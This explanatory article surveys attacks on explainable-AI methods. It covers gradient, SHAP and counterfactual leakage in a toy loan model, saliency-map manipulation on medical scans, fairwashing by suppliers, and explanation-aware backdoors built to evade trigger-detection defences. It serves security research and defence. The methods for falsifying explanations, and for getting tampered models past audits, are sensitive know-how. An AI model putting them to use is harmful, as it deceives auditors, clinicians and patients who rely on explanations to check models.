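# How the attack surface of an explainable AI method depends on the technique and the application domain

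## Explanation methods, what each discloses, and who might attack

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that studies why a model gave a particular output. A modern model may combine its inputs through millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read a reason off them directly. An explanation method, or explainer, takes a model and an input and returns a reason for the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the aim as a qualitative understanding of how the parts of an input, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image, relate to the prediction. Developers use explainers to find faults in their models, and auditors use them to look for discrimination. European data-protection and AI law gives some organisations another reason to provide explanations.

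An explanation is another system output that an attacker can read or tamper with. A system's attack surface is the set of all points where an attacker can do either. A threat model describes who the attackers are, what they want, what they know and what they can access or change.

Most popular explainers are post-hoc, meaning they run on a finished model, separately from the computation that produced the prediction. Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey in security research) points out that the explanation can therefore differ from what the model actually did, and that an adversary can exploit the difference. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), a white paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), calls the secure and reliable use of XAI methods in product assessments and consumer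 protection questionable.

A toy lending model is enough to show what the main methods compute. It gives each applicant the score

s = 2·income + 1·savings − 3·debt − 1,

with all three features in scaled units, and the lender refuses anyone whose score is below 0. An applicant at (1, 1, 1) scores −1 and gets a refusal. Real credit models have more features and are often not linear, so some of what follows is exact only for the toy.

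### Gradients

The gradient of a model lists, feature by feature, how fast the output changes as that feature changes. For a model f and an input x with n features, the explanation is

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ).

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) gives an early version of the idea, using the gradient of the probability that the model assigns to a class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradients to image classifiers. They computed the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel and displayed the sizes of the derivatives as an image called a saliency map. They argued that in a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient gives that function's weights.

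For the loan model, the gradient is (2, 1, −3). These are the model's weights, which are the same for every applicant, so the explanation discloses nearly all of the lender's model but nothing about the person who asked. Only the constant −1 is missing, which an attacker can calculate from a single known score. Reporting the gradient of an approval probability instead would hide little. If the lender converts s to a probability with the standard logistic curve, the gradient at this applicant shrinks to about (0.39, 0.20, −0.59), but its proportions don't change.

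The gradient is normally computed by someone who holds the model, because the calculation runs backwards through its internal layers. This takes little compute, and Simonyan and colleagues needed one backward pass per saliency map.

### Perturbed queries: LIME and SHAP

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, needs no view of the inside. It makes many altered copies of the input, asks the model for its output on each copy, and fits a simple model to the answers. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit. Formally it picks

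ξ(x) = argmin over g of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where g ranges over simple models, L measures how badly g reproduces f on the copies, πₓ is the weight for closeness to x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, the copies are versions with some words missing; for images, versions with some patches greyed out. One of the timing examples in Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a single prediction.

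SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Let F be the set of all features and v(S) the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. Feature i then receives the Shapley value

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

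with the sum running over every set S that leaves out i. In words, let the features join one at a time, note how much the expected output moves when i joins, and average that movement over all possible orders.

Suppose the average applicant is at (0.5, 2, 0.5), which scores 0.5 and earns a loan. Start there and swap in the refused applicant's values. Raising income from 0.5 to 1 lifts the score to 1.5. Lowering savings from 2 to 1 brings it back to 0.5, and raising debt from 0.5 to 1 drops it to −1. The Shapley values are therefore (1, −1, −1.5), and they add up exactly to the gap between the two scores, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. In a linear model the order of swapping makes no difference. When the features are also independent of one another, the long formula shrinks to

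φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of the feature.

Each value is thus a model weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's figure and the average. Anyone who knows the weights and averages can recover what the applicant entered on the form from the reasons given for the refusal, by dividing each value by its weight and adding the average. For income, this gives 1/2 + 0.5 = 1, and the same steps give 1 for savings and 1 for debt.

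Explainers that share a method name can disclose different things about the same model. On the loan model, a LIME-style explainer that switches each feature between the applicant's value and the average, and fits a line with a constant term and no complexity penalty, returns (1, −1, −1.5). One that nudges the features' numerical values up and down returns (2, 1, −3).

The intermediate applicants in the SHAP calculation, such as (1, 2, 0.5), are artificial. LIME and many versions of SHAP rely on such off-distribution queries, which are inputs unlike the real data, and a model could in principle produce misleading explanations by treating them differently from real inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, contrast two ways to represent an absent feature. An explainer can fill it in from reference data, which produces the artificial points, or condition on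 the features that are present, which stays closer to the data but requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. The two approaches agree in general only when the features are independent, and income and debt are unlikely to be.

### Searching for a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate it with a loan refused at an annual income of £30,000 that the lender would have granted at £45,000. Such a statement can help a person find recourse, the changes that would turn the refusal into an approval. The search holds the model fixed and looks for an input x′ that solves

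argmin over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the output the person wants and d is a distance. The squared term pulls x′ towards the wanted output, the distance pulls it back towards the person's real data, and the search raises λ until the output comes close enough to the target.

With squared Euclidean distance and a target of 0, the loan model shows the trade-off between distance and score. At λ = 1, the search stops at a score of about −0.07, which is still a refusal. As λ grows, the search settles at about (1.14, 1.07, 0.79), which means slightly more income and savings and about a fifth less debt. This point lies on the decision boundary, where the model switches from refusal to approval.

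The step from (1, 1, 1) to the counterfactual is about (0.14, 0.07, −0.21), a ratio of 2 : 1 : −3. This one counterfactual reveals a point on the boundary and the boundary's slope, which together define the lender's complete rule. It is also constructed to be close to the applicant's record, so a stranger who reads it learns roughly what the applicant earns and owes.

A different distance measure discloses less. Wachter and colleagues recommend summing the absolute changes, each divided by the typical spread of its feature, because this tends to leave most features unchanged. If all three loan features have the same spread, the answer becomes "cut your debt by a third". That is easier to act on, and it reveals one point on the boundary but only a little about the slope. On real data, the choice of distance can change the advice completely. Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would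 give several law students an average predicted grade. For one student, the counterfactual based on Euclidean distance lowered the earlier grade-point average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed the entrance-exam score. The one based on the spread-adjusted distance kept the grade-point average and lowered the exam score from 39 to 34. For the Black students, the counterfactuals also changed race to white, which exposed the model's dependence on race. An auditor would want to see that dependence, but a lender with a similar model might not.

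### What an attacker may want

One possible goal of an attack is explanation manipulation, which means making the explanation false or misleading while the prediction stays about the same. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) catalogues attacks that alter the input, the data, the model or the explainer itself. Manipulation meant to make an unfair model appear fair is usually called fairwashing.

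A small change may be enough. If the lender compares the refused applicant with the average refused applicant, at (0.5, 0.5, 1), instead of the average applicant, the SHAP formula gives (1, 0.5, 0), which is correct for that reference. But debt now has an attribution of zero, although it has the largest weight in the model, and no feature counts against the refused applicant.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) lists four things that whoever provides the explanation can control: the reference dataset, the choice of algorithm, its parameters and the exact shape of the decision boundary. It argues that these leave enough freedom to produce explanations nobody can contest, even without optimising against any particular method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between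 two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. With that much disagreement, an owner has plenty of explanations to choose from, and an outsider has no simple way to show that the choice was dishonest.

Other attackers use an accurate explanation to change a prediction. The loan gradient shows that a unit of debt moves the score three times as far as a unit of savings, so an applicant who intends to lie knows to misstate debt rather than savings. Someone who conceals a third of their debt reaches the same approved score as someone who repays a third of it, so it is hard to tell gaming from recourse using the model alone. Attackers of image classifiers use explanations to find the few pixels that matter and change only those. Noppel and Wressnegger add a variant in which the attacker changes the prediction but keeps the explanation looking normal to an analyst who checks it.

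Model extraction means building a copy of a model from the original's outputs. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree. A copy with high fidelity can still be inaccurate if it repeats the original's mistakes.

The remaining goal is to learn private data. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data. Input reconstruction recovers the data from which someone computed an explanation, as in the SHAP arithmetic above. The difference matters for defence because a safeguard that protects only training records would not have prevented the leak of the refused applicant's record, which the lender may never have used for training.

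### Who attacks

The same explanation offers different opportunities to different people. In the loan case they might look like this.

| Attacker | What they can touch | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner (the lender) | Model, explainer and reference data | Make refusals hard to contest, or an unfair model look fair |
| Supplier | Model or explanation software before delivery | Get a flawed product past the lender's checks |
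| Applicant | Their own application and its explanation | Approval, by honest or dishonest means |
| Outside customer | The query interface, many times over | A copy of the model, or facts about its training data |
| Insider | Weights, gradients, training data and logs | Any of these, for gain or sabotage |
| Thief of stored reports | Explanations written for other people | Those people's private data |

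Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, found that most published attacks on explanations assume knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method. This suggests that developers and malicious insiders are usually best placed to falsify explanations, although an outsider may still be able to alter an input. A model's owner can also steer an explanation through settings that look ordinary. Attacks on privacy and attempts to copy a model require much less, often only the ability to send queries and read the replies, so many of the people who could carry them out are outside the organisation.

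Owners also have an option that no one else has. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that someone who controls the whole system can keep the original model for the predictions and take the explanations from somewhere else. Comparing the system's predictions with the original model's will then never reveal a discrepancy.

### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Security researchers often call an attacker "black-box" if the model's parameters are hidden. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 attack studies, argue that this term is too broad. A service that answers only "refused" and one that returns a full gradient both hide their parameters, but the second would reveal the loan model's weights in one reply. Oksuz et al. therefore record what the attacker knows about the model separately from how the attacker gets the explanation, and they name five ways of getting it.

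The simplest way for an attacker to obtain an explanation is to query the target's service, which returns one along with its decision. An organisation can limit this access by changing what the service returns, to whom and how often.

An explanation can also be attacker-derived, meaning that the attacker computes it without the service ever returning one. Suppose the lender publishes only scores. The attacker queries (1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2) and receives −1, 1, 0 and −4. Subtracting the first score from each of the others gives 2, 1 and −3, which is the gradient the lender thought it was withholding. Switching off the explanation feature does not prevent this, although for complex models the attacker gets only an approximation of the gradient.

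Secondary disclosure occurs when an adversary obtains an explanation legitimately given to someone else, whether the recipient shared it or it was intercepted or stolen. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to name three parties in these cases: the caller who requested the explanation, the data subject whose record it concerns, and the adversary. On the loan model, an adversary could submit two applications of their own that differ in every feature and compare the two SHAP reports to work out the weights and averages. They could then decode a stolen report about a stranger. Limits on the number of queries would do little to stop this attack, since it needs only two.

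Privileged access covers quantities that normally exist only during training, debugging or internal analysis, such as measures of how much each training record influenced a prediction. Insiders and auditors may see these quantities, but members of the public usually cannot, so a successful attack that uses them is weak evidence about how risky a public service is.

The fifth path is a released global artifact, typically a simple substitute model that an organisation publishes to describe its whole system. The lender might publish a short scorecard that approximates a larger model. Anyone can then study the scorecard for as long as they like, and controls on individual queries can't stop them.

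### Marginal leakage

A successful attack on a system with explanations does not prove that the explanations were to blame, because the predictions leak too. Oksuz and colleagues compare the same attacker with and without the explanation:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q).

Here M is a measure of attack success, A the attack, o the model's predictions, e the explanations, K the attacker's background knowledge and Q the number of queries allowed. Marginal leakage is attack success with the explanation minus attack success without it, all else held fixed. The sign flips for measures where a lower value means a more successful attack, such as reconstruction error.

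On the loan model, an attacker who sees exact scores needs four queries to find the three weights and the constant, and an attacker who also receives the gradient needs one. Saving three queries makes little difference to the lender's risk. With 300 features, however, the attacker needs 301 queries without the gradient and one with it. If the lender returns only "approved" or "refused", an attacker without the gradient must find the boundary by trial and error, so the gradient is far more useful. An explainer's marginal leakage can therefore be small or large, depending on what else the service returns.

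Published results often fall short of this standard. A new attack may combine explanations with a better search procedure or extra data, so its improvement over older attacks has several causes. Oksuz and colleagues cite a membership-inference attack by Liu and colleagues, where a version without explanations also clearly beat the older methods. Query counts are also hard to compare, because one request can trigger many model evaluations. A request for exact Shapley values on the loan model, against a single reference applicant, makes the service evaluate the model at up to eight points, while a request for a LIME explanation may trigger thousands of evaluations. Studies of the same attack can therefore report very different totals depending on whether they count requests or evaluations.

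## Saliency maps on medical images

The loan model's gradient is (2, 1, −3) for every applicant, so nothing an applicant writes on the form can alter it. The networks used on X-rays and MRI scans are nonlinear, and their gradients vary from image to image. An attacker who can make a very small change to a scan can therefore redraw its saliency map without changing the diagnosis, and one who supplies the model can choose in advance what its maps will show. Saliency maps can also leak information about the model and patients, but the attacks below aim to falsify the maps.

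### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced attacks of this kind, and one of their motivating examples was medical. A classifier labels a pathology image malignant, and a clinician uses the saliency map to decide which part to examine or where to take a biopsy. A second image looks identical and also gets the label "malignant", but its map points somewhere else. Ghorbani and colleagues call an explanation fragile if such a pair of images exists. To find one, the attacker solves

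maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i and an unchanged label,

where x is the image, δ the change to it, I the saliency map, D a measure of how far two maps differ and ε a cap on the change to any one pixel. Depending on the choice of D, the attack drains importance from the pixels that had the most, shifts the map's centre of mass, or moves importance into a region the attacker picks. In one example the bright area moved from a truck to the cloud above it, and the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck.

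The main test compared three explanation methods on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The methods were the plain gradient; integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients at points between a reference image and the real one; and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image. Integrated gradients was the hardest to attack, but all three were vulnerable.

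Random noise also changed the maps considerably. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel's value by 8 (out of 255), the maps before and after shared, on average, less than 30% of their 1,000 most salient pixels. But the noise rearranged the fine detail and mostly left the map's overall shape alone, while the deliberate attack moved the whole bright region. A low overlap between top pixels is therefore weak evidence that a human reader would be misled.

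### Why the map moves and the diagnosis doesn't

A model with two input pixels can reproduce the effect. Let its output be the larger of the two values, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). At (1, 0.99) the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the saliency map assigns all the importance to the first pixel. Changing each pixel by 0.01, to (0.99, 1), leaves the output at 1 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), so the map now assigns all the importance to the second pixel.

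Both maps are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient accurately measures the network's sensitivity at each image, and that the network is the fragile part. Most image networks of the period contained many switches like the one in this model because they were built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. The two-pixel model needs only one ReLU, since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂).

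For a smooth score S, the change in the gradient is approximately

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ H·δ,

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which lists how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each pixel changes. In a linear model every second derivative is zero. The gradient is the same everywhere, and the attacker has nothing to work with.

Putting a single curve on top of a linear model, S = g(w·x), does not create much of an opening either. Ghorbani and colleagues treat it as the simplest vulnerable model, because a change of ε in every pixel, each in the direction of its weight's sign, alters the gradient by a relative amount of

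ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) · g″/g′,

and the sum of weights can grow with the number of pixels. But this factor is the same for every pixel. A map of relative importance would look exactly as it did before, just as the logistic curve shrank the loan model's gradient without changing its proportions. The prediction would move as well. Redrawing the map while holding the output still takes a network with more than one layer.

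Images with more pixels are also easier to attack in deeper networks, at least in experiments. Ghorbani and colleagues found the small CIFAR-10 pictures harder to attack than the larger ImageNet photographs. Medical scans are rarely small, so their size is unlikely to make them safer.

That leaves the diagnosis. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, work out which small changes to a scan affect a classifier's probabilities. With two possible diagnoses, the change in the probabilities (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance-like quantity) is approximately

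½ · p₁ · p₂ · (∇s·δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities and s is the difference between the two classes' scores. Only the part of δ that lies along the single direction ∇s matters. A scan of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 independent directions of change, so 65,535 of them leave the diagnosis almost untouched. With C classes, at most C − 1 directions matter, which gives an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes up to 999.

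A yes-or-no medical classifier may therefore give an attacker slightly more ways to alter an image without changing the output than the networks in most published attacks do. However, the formula holds only for very small changes, and many of the directions that don't affect the output may not affect the saliency map either.

### Drawing a chosen map

Scrambling a map is less useful to an attacker than choosing what it shows. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can make an image produce almost any map. They look for a manipulated image x′ that minimises

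L = ‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation method, hᵗ the target map, g the network's output for all classes and γ a number that sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second keeps the output where it was, including the probabilities of the classes that did not win. The search adjusts the pixels over a few thousand small steps.

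To improve the map a little at a time, the attacker needs to know how the gradient changes with each pixel, but in a ReLU network that change is zero nearly everywhere. In the two-pixel model, for example, the map does not change at all until it flips. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore ran the search on a copy of the network with smoothed ReLUs, then tested the resulting images on the original network.

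They attacked six explanation methods:

| Method | How it scores a pixel |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate at which the output changes with the pixel |
| Gradient × input | That rate multiplied by the pixel's value |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients accumulated on the way from a reference image |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative parts discarded on the way back through the network |
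| Layer-wise relevance propagation | A share of the output, passed back from layer to layer |
| Pattern attribution | A gradient calculation with each layer's weights multiplied by learned patterns |

The experiment tested the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, using VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. Each run picked two ImageNet images at random and altered one to make its saliency map resemble the other's. In one case, a photograph of a dog produced the map of a cat. Every altered image kept its classification and closely resembled the original, and the new maps closely resembled the targets. The median change in the classifier's output was on the order of 10⁻³ for all six methods. Three other network architectures gave comparable results. In another example, an altered image produced a map that spelled out a sentence saying the explanation had been manipulated.

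This attack needs the network's weights. An outsider who can only submit images and read the results would have to find another way.

### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the result geometrically. The images for which the network gives the predicted class the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. In the two-pixel model, the images with an output of 1 form two lines that meet in a right angle at (1, 1). The gradient is (1, 0) along one line and (0, 1) along the other, and the attack moves the image around the corner from one line to the other.

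How far a map can move depends on how sharply the surface bends:

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λmax| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀).

Here p and p₀ are nearby images on the same surface, and h is the gradient scaled to length one, so that only relative importance counts. The principal curvatures of a surface measure how sharply it bends in different directions, and λmax is the one with the largest absolute value in the neighbourhood. The distance d(p, p₀) is the length of the shortest path between the two images along the surface. This path can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two images that look the same can have very different maps.

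The second inequality applies to networks that use a rounded version of the ReLU called softplus,

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz)).

A larger β makes the corner sharper and brings the function closer to a ReLU. C is a constant that depends on the network's weights.

In the two-pixel model, replacing the ReLU with softplus gives a maximum curvature of about 0.71β, so C is about 0.71. The two images are about 0.014 apart, so with β = 1 the map can move by no more than about 0.01. With β = 1,000 the bound is above 10, which doesn't constrain the map because two arrows of length one can never be more than 2 apart. A true ReLU has an infinitely sharp corner, so the theorem gives no bound for it.

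The bound limits what an attacker can do, so a small value is reassuring, but a large one does not prove that an attack exists. The bound also covers only the gradient. In the doctoral dissertation *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) cautions that such guarantees do not necessarily apply to the methods people use in practice. For example, Grad-CAM, a popular method that produces coarse heatmaps, depends on the activity inside the network as well as the gradient.

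### Smoothing as a defence

Since the bound shrinks as β decreases, Dombrowski and colleagues propose calculating explanations with a small β, around 1. The original network still makes the diagnosis, and only the explanation comes from the rounded copy. On manipulated images, lowering β restored the original map for all the methods they considered.

An older technique called SmoothGrad has a similar effect. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a network with one layer, averaging over a particular kind of noise is the same as using a smaller β. For deeper networks, they found only that the two methods produce similar-looking maps. Smoothing with β takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while SmoothGrad takes one of each for every noisy copy and typically uses 10 to 50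 copies.

Besides taking computing time, smoothing gets some of its stability from explaining a different function from the one that made the diagnosis. In the two-pixel model with β = 1, the attack moves the map from (0.5025, 0.4975) to (0.4975, 0.5025), a change nobody would notice. But the rounded function gives an output of about 1.69 at these points, where the real one gives 1. At (1, 0), a small change to the second pixel has no effect on the real output, yet the smoothed map still assigns that pixel 27% of the importance. This mismatch may be smaller in a deep network, but there is still a trade-off between stability and fidelity to the real function.

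An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this and found both kinds of smoothing substantially more robust than the unsmoothed methods. Smoothing therefore makes the attack harder but does not guarantee protection. Other defences combine several explanation methods or pick one at random for each image. However, Noppel reports that an attack on one method can also work on related methods, and demonstrates an attack that targets three methods at once.

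### Changing the model instead

Smoothing is designed for cases where the image has been tampered with but the model is sound. It is less clear how much smoothing can help when the supplier has tampered with the model and the image is genuine.

Suppose the corner pixel of every scan is black, with a value of 0. A supplier adds 1,000 times that pixel's value to the model's score. Every real scan gets the same score as before, so a hospital that tests the model on real scans will find nothing wrong. But the gradient now has a value of 1,000 in the corner, and the saliency map shows one bright dot on an almost empty background.

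Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove a general version. They assume that real images vary in only d independent directions, far fewer than the number of pixels D. In mathematical terms, the data lie on a d-dimensional surface (a manifold) inside a D-dimensional space. For any model and any target map hᵗ, there is then a second model that gives the same output on all real data and whose own map h̃ satisfies

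(1/D) · Σᵢ (h̃ᵢ(x) − hᵢᵗ(x))² ≤ d/D,

with both maps scaled so that no entry is larger than 0.5. Training fixes how the output changes along the d directions in which real images vary. In the remaining D − d directions there are no data, and the supplier can set the gradient to anything. If scans of 50,000 pixels varied in only 500 ways, to pick round numbers, the mean squared error would be at most 0.01.

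The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not how to build it. For linear models, Anders and colleagues construct it explicitly. In one example, a bank's loan model has a weight of 0.9 on the applicant's gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and then adds 1,000 × (0.4·income − tax) to the score. The added term is always zero, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, so gender makes up almost none of the explanation. For deep networks, they adjust the weights using a two-part objective like the one in Dombrowski and colleagues' attack, and report that the false maps also appear on images the network did not see in training.

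A medical supplier could have a similar reason to cheat. Developers use saliency maps to find models that rely on irrelevant clues. Noppel mentions a well-known photograph collection in which the pictures of horses could be recognised by their watermarks. A classifier that had learned to recognise a hospital's label on its X-rays would be much easier to sell if the map highlighted the lungs instead of the label.

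Anders and colleagues' defence keeps only the part of the map that lies along the directions in which real data vary. In the corner-pixel example, this removes the bright dot. The supplier can't easily get around the defence, because faking the gradient in those directions would change the predictions on real images. But the defender has to estimate the directions from data, and the defence works less well if the estimate is poor.

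### Misleading heatmaps in Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM has its own weakness, which comes from using the gradient of one class's raw score. It uses this gradient to weight the network's internal feature maps, which record where in the image the network detected various patterns. The final probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores, so scores of 5 and 3 give the same probabilities (88% and 12%) as scores of 105 and 103. A supplier can therefore add the same image-dependent amount to every class's score, which changes the gradient without changing any of the probabilities.

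Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, trained models whose heatmaps highlight the border of the image instead of its centre. They also made these false heatmaps about as spread out as ordinary ones, so that they would look more realistic. The manipulation did not reduce performance on a task with seven classes of iris images, including healthy, diseased and printed eyes. The manipulated models scored 0.977, against 0.972 for models trained with guidance from human annotations.

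They remedy this by taking the gradient of the difference between the chosen class's score and the average score of the other classes, so any amount that the supplier adds to all the scores cancels out. On unmanipulated models, the new maps are practically identical to Grad-CAM's and take about as long to compute.

To test it, Piland and colleagues manipulated four ImageNet networks and measured how much each type of map changed on 5,000 images, with 0 meaning no change:

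| Network | Grad-CAM | Version with the average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.102 | 0.046 |
| ResNet | 0.232 | 0.057 |
| Inception | 0.255 | 0.040 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.111 | 0.115 |

The improvement is large on three networks and absent on ConvNeXt, the most recent of the four designs. Piland and colleagues also used one manipulated model per architecture for all the map types, so they did not test what would happen if a supplier tried to defeat the new method specifically.

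### Backdoors that cover for themselves

A hospital might well become suspicious of a model whose saliency maps highlight the border of every scan. Saliency maps can also expose an ordinary backdoor, which changes a model's behavior only when an image contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner. The trigger determines the prediction, so it tends to be highlighted in the map. Noppel's explanation-aware backdoors are designed to keep the map from revealing the trigger.

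The attacker fine-tunes a good model on a mixture of clean images and images with the trigger. The model learns to keep its usual predictions and maps on clean images and to produce the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. The attack can change only the map, change both the map and the prediction, or change only the prediction and keep the map that the clean image would have had. The last version might be the most dangerous in a hospital, since a wrong diagnosis would come with a heatmap that looks normal.

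Noppel tested the attack on plain gradients, Grad-CAM and a related heatmap method, and reports that it works on all three. One model can hold several triggers, each with its own prediction and false map. The backdoors also evaded two defences, SentiNet and Februus, that use explanations to search for triggers.

The main advantage of a backdoor for an attacker is speed. Noppel found that crafting individual changes against Grad-CAM took about 90 seconds for a batch of ten images on a consumer graphics card. With a backdoor, the attacker only has to stamp the trigger on the image. But someone must control the training or replace the finished model, and someone must get the trigger onto the scans, for instance through compromised software that prepares images for the classifier.

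### An attack without the model's internals

The attacks described so far require access to the model's weights or control over its training. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that needs only a system's predictions and explanations, and a supply of other images.

The attacker submits the original image and notes which class the network ranks second. If a picture of a dog has "cat" as its second class, the attacker takes an image that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence, requests its explanation, and picks out the features that contributed most. The attacker then blends a faint copy of these features into the dog picture, which completes the attack without a repeated search.

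Pesce and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a conventional image network (ResNet-18) and a transformer (ViT-B16), and compared it with random noise of matching strength. The table gives results for a 6% blend that uses the top tenth of the features. The map change is the total difference between the two maps as a share of the original map, so it can exceed 100%.

| Network and explanation method | Map change: attack | Map change: noise | Confidence change: attack | Confidence change: noise |
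|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, saliency map | 61.3% | 52.2% | 2.5 points | 0.9 points |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.3 points | 0.9 points |
| ViT-B16, saliency map | 75.4% | 40.7% | 1.8 points | 0.5 points |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

On the transformer, the attack changes the map about twice as much as noise does. On ResNet-18 it has only a small advantage, and with very few features noise changes the map more (15.1% against 11.5% for the attack in the weakest DeepLIFT SHAP setting). Pesce and colleagues describe their method as significantly better than the baseline, which is fair for the transformer but overstates the ResNet-18 results. At the strongest settings, the predicted class's confidence shifts by more than 10 points, so the attack would no longer leave the diagnosis untouched.

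The attack is also cruder than Dombrowski and colleagues' because it disrupts the map without letting the attacker choose a new one. A clinician might discard a scrambled map. The attack still matters because it requires no inside knowledge, and any system that shows its users a heatmap gives them most of what they need to carry it out.

### Who could do this in a hospital

These attacks are laboratory demonstrations, mostly on everyday photographs, not hospital incidents. How much they matter in medicine depends on who has both the access and a reason to carry them out.

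Patients don't normally handle their own image files. To alter a scan, an attacker has to intercept it between the scanner and the classifier, so the likely attackers are staff, contractors or intruders on the hospital network. Noppel also raises the possibility of tampered sensors that insert a pattern when someone activates them.

Anyone with that access could also attack the diagnosis itself, which may be easier. *Secure Diagnostics* (Najafi, Pashanejad et al., 2025) tested classifiers that detect fractures in X-rays. A standard network classified 93.5% of the test images correctly, but none after an attack that changed each pixel by at most 4/255. So an attacker who wants to harm a patient or justify an expensive procedure has little reason to falsify the map and leave the diagnosis correct, unless a wrong diagnosis would attract attention or the map itself guides later decisions.

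A biopsy is such a case. A classifier might correctly label a breast scan malignant while the map highlights healthy tissue. If the map determines where the needle goes, the sample will show no cancer, and the correct label will look like a false alarm. A radiologist who can see the tumour on the scan would probably object. The risk is greater when the tumour is hard to see, which is also when a radiologist is most likely to want help from the map.

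The most plausible attack in this section seems to be a supplier secretly training a model to produce convincing saliency maps. Suppliers control training, don't need to tamper with patients' scans, and can affect every hospital that buys the product. They also have a commercial motive to get a flawed model through evaluation.

Training can also help the defence. Najafi and colleagues adapted five networks already trained to resist attacks on predictions. The networks' predictions remained correct for 69% to 87% of the X-rays under the same attack. The researchers also report that the more robust models' maps agreed better with the fracture regions a surgeon had marked. This suggests that such networks produce more sensible maps, but it does not show that the maps are harder to falsify, because the researchers did not attack them.

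### Whether clinicians notice

It is hard to tell from these experiments whether a clinician would notice a false map. Piland and colleagues compared their maps numerically and left studies with human readers to future work. Pesce and colleagues used a similarity score to judge how visible their changes to an image were.

Some evidence suggests that heatmaps affect how people use an AI system. Noppel describes an experiment in which 410 participants picked mushrooms in a virtual forest and decided, with advice from an AI app, whether to eat them. Those who also saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were better at judging how far to trust the app. This improvement depended on the heatmaps being genuine, and a falsified map could exploit the same reliance on heatmaps to mislead users.

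### Maps that are wrong without an attacker

A saliency map can mislead even if nobody has interfered with it. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven saliency methods on a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. In the malignant example they show, all the class-specific maps highlight the lesion, so a clinician would probably have accepted any of them. But the methods differed substantially in how well they identified what the model uses.

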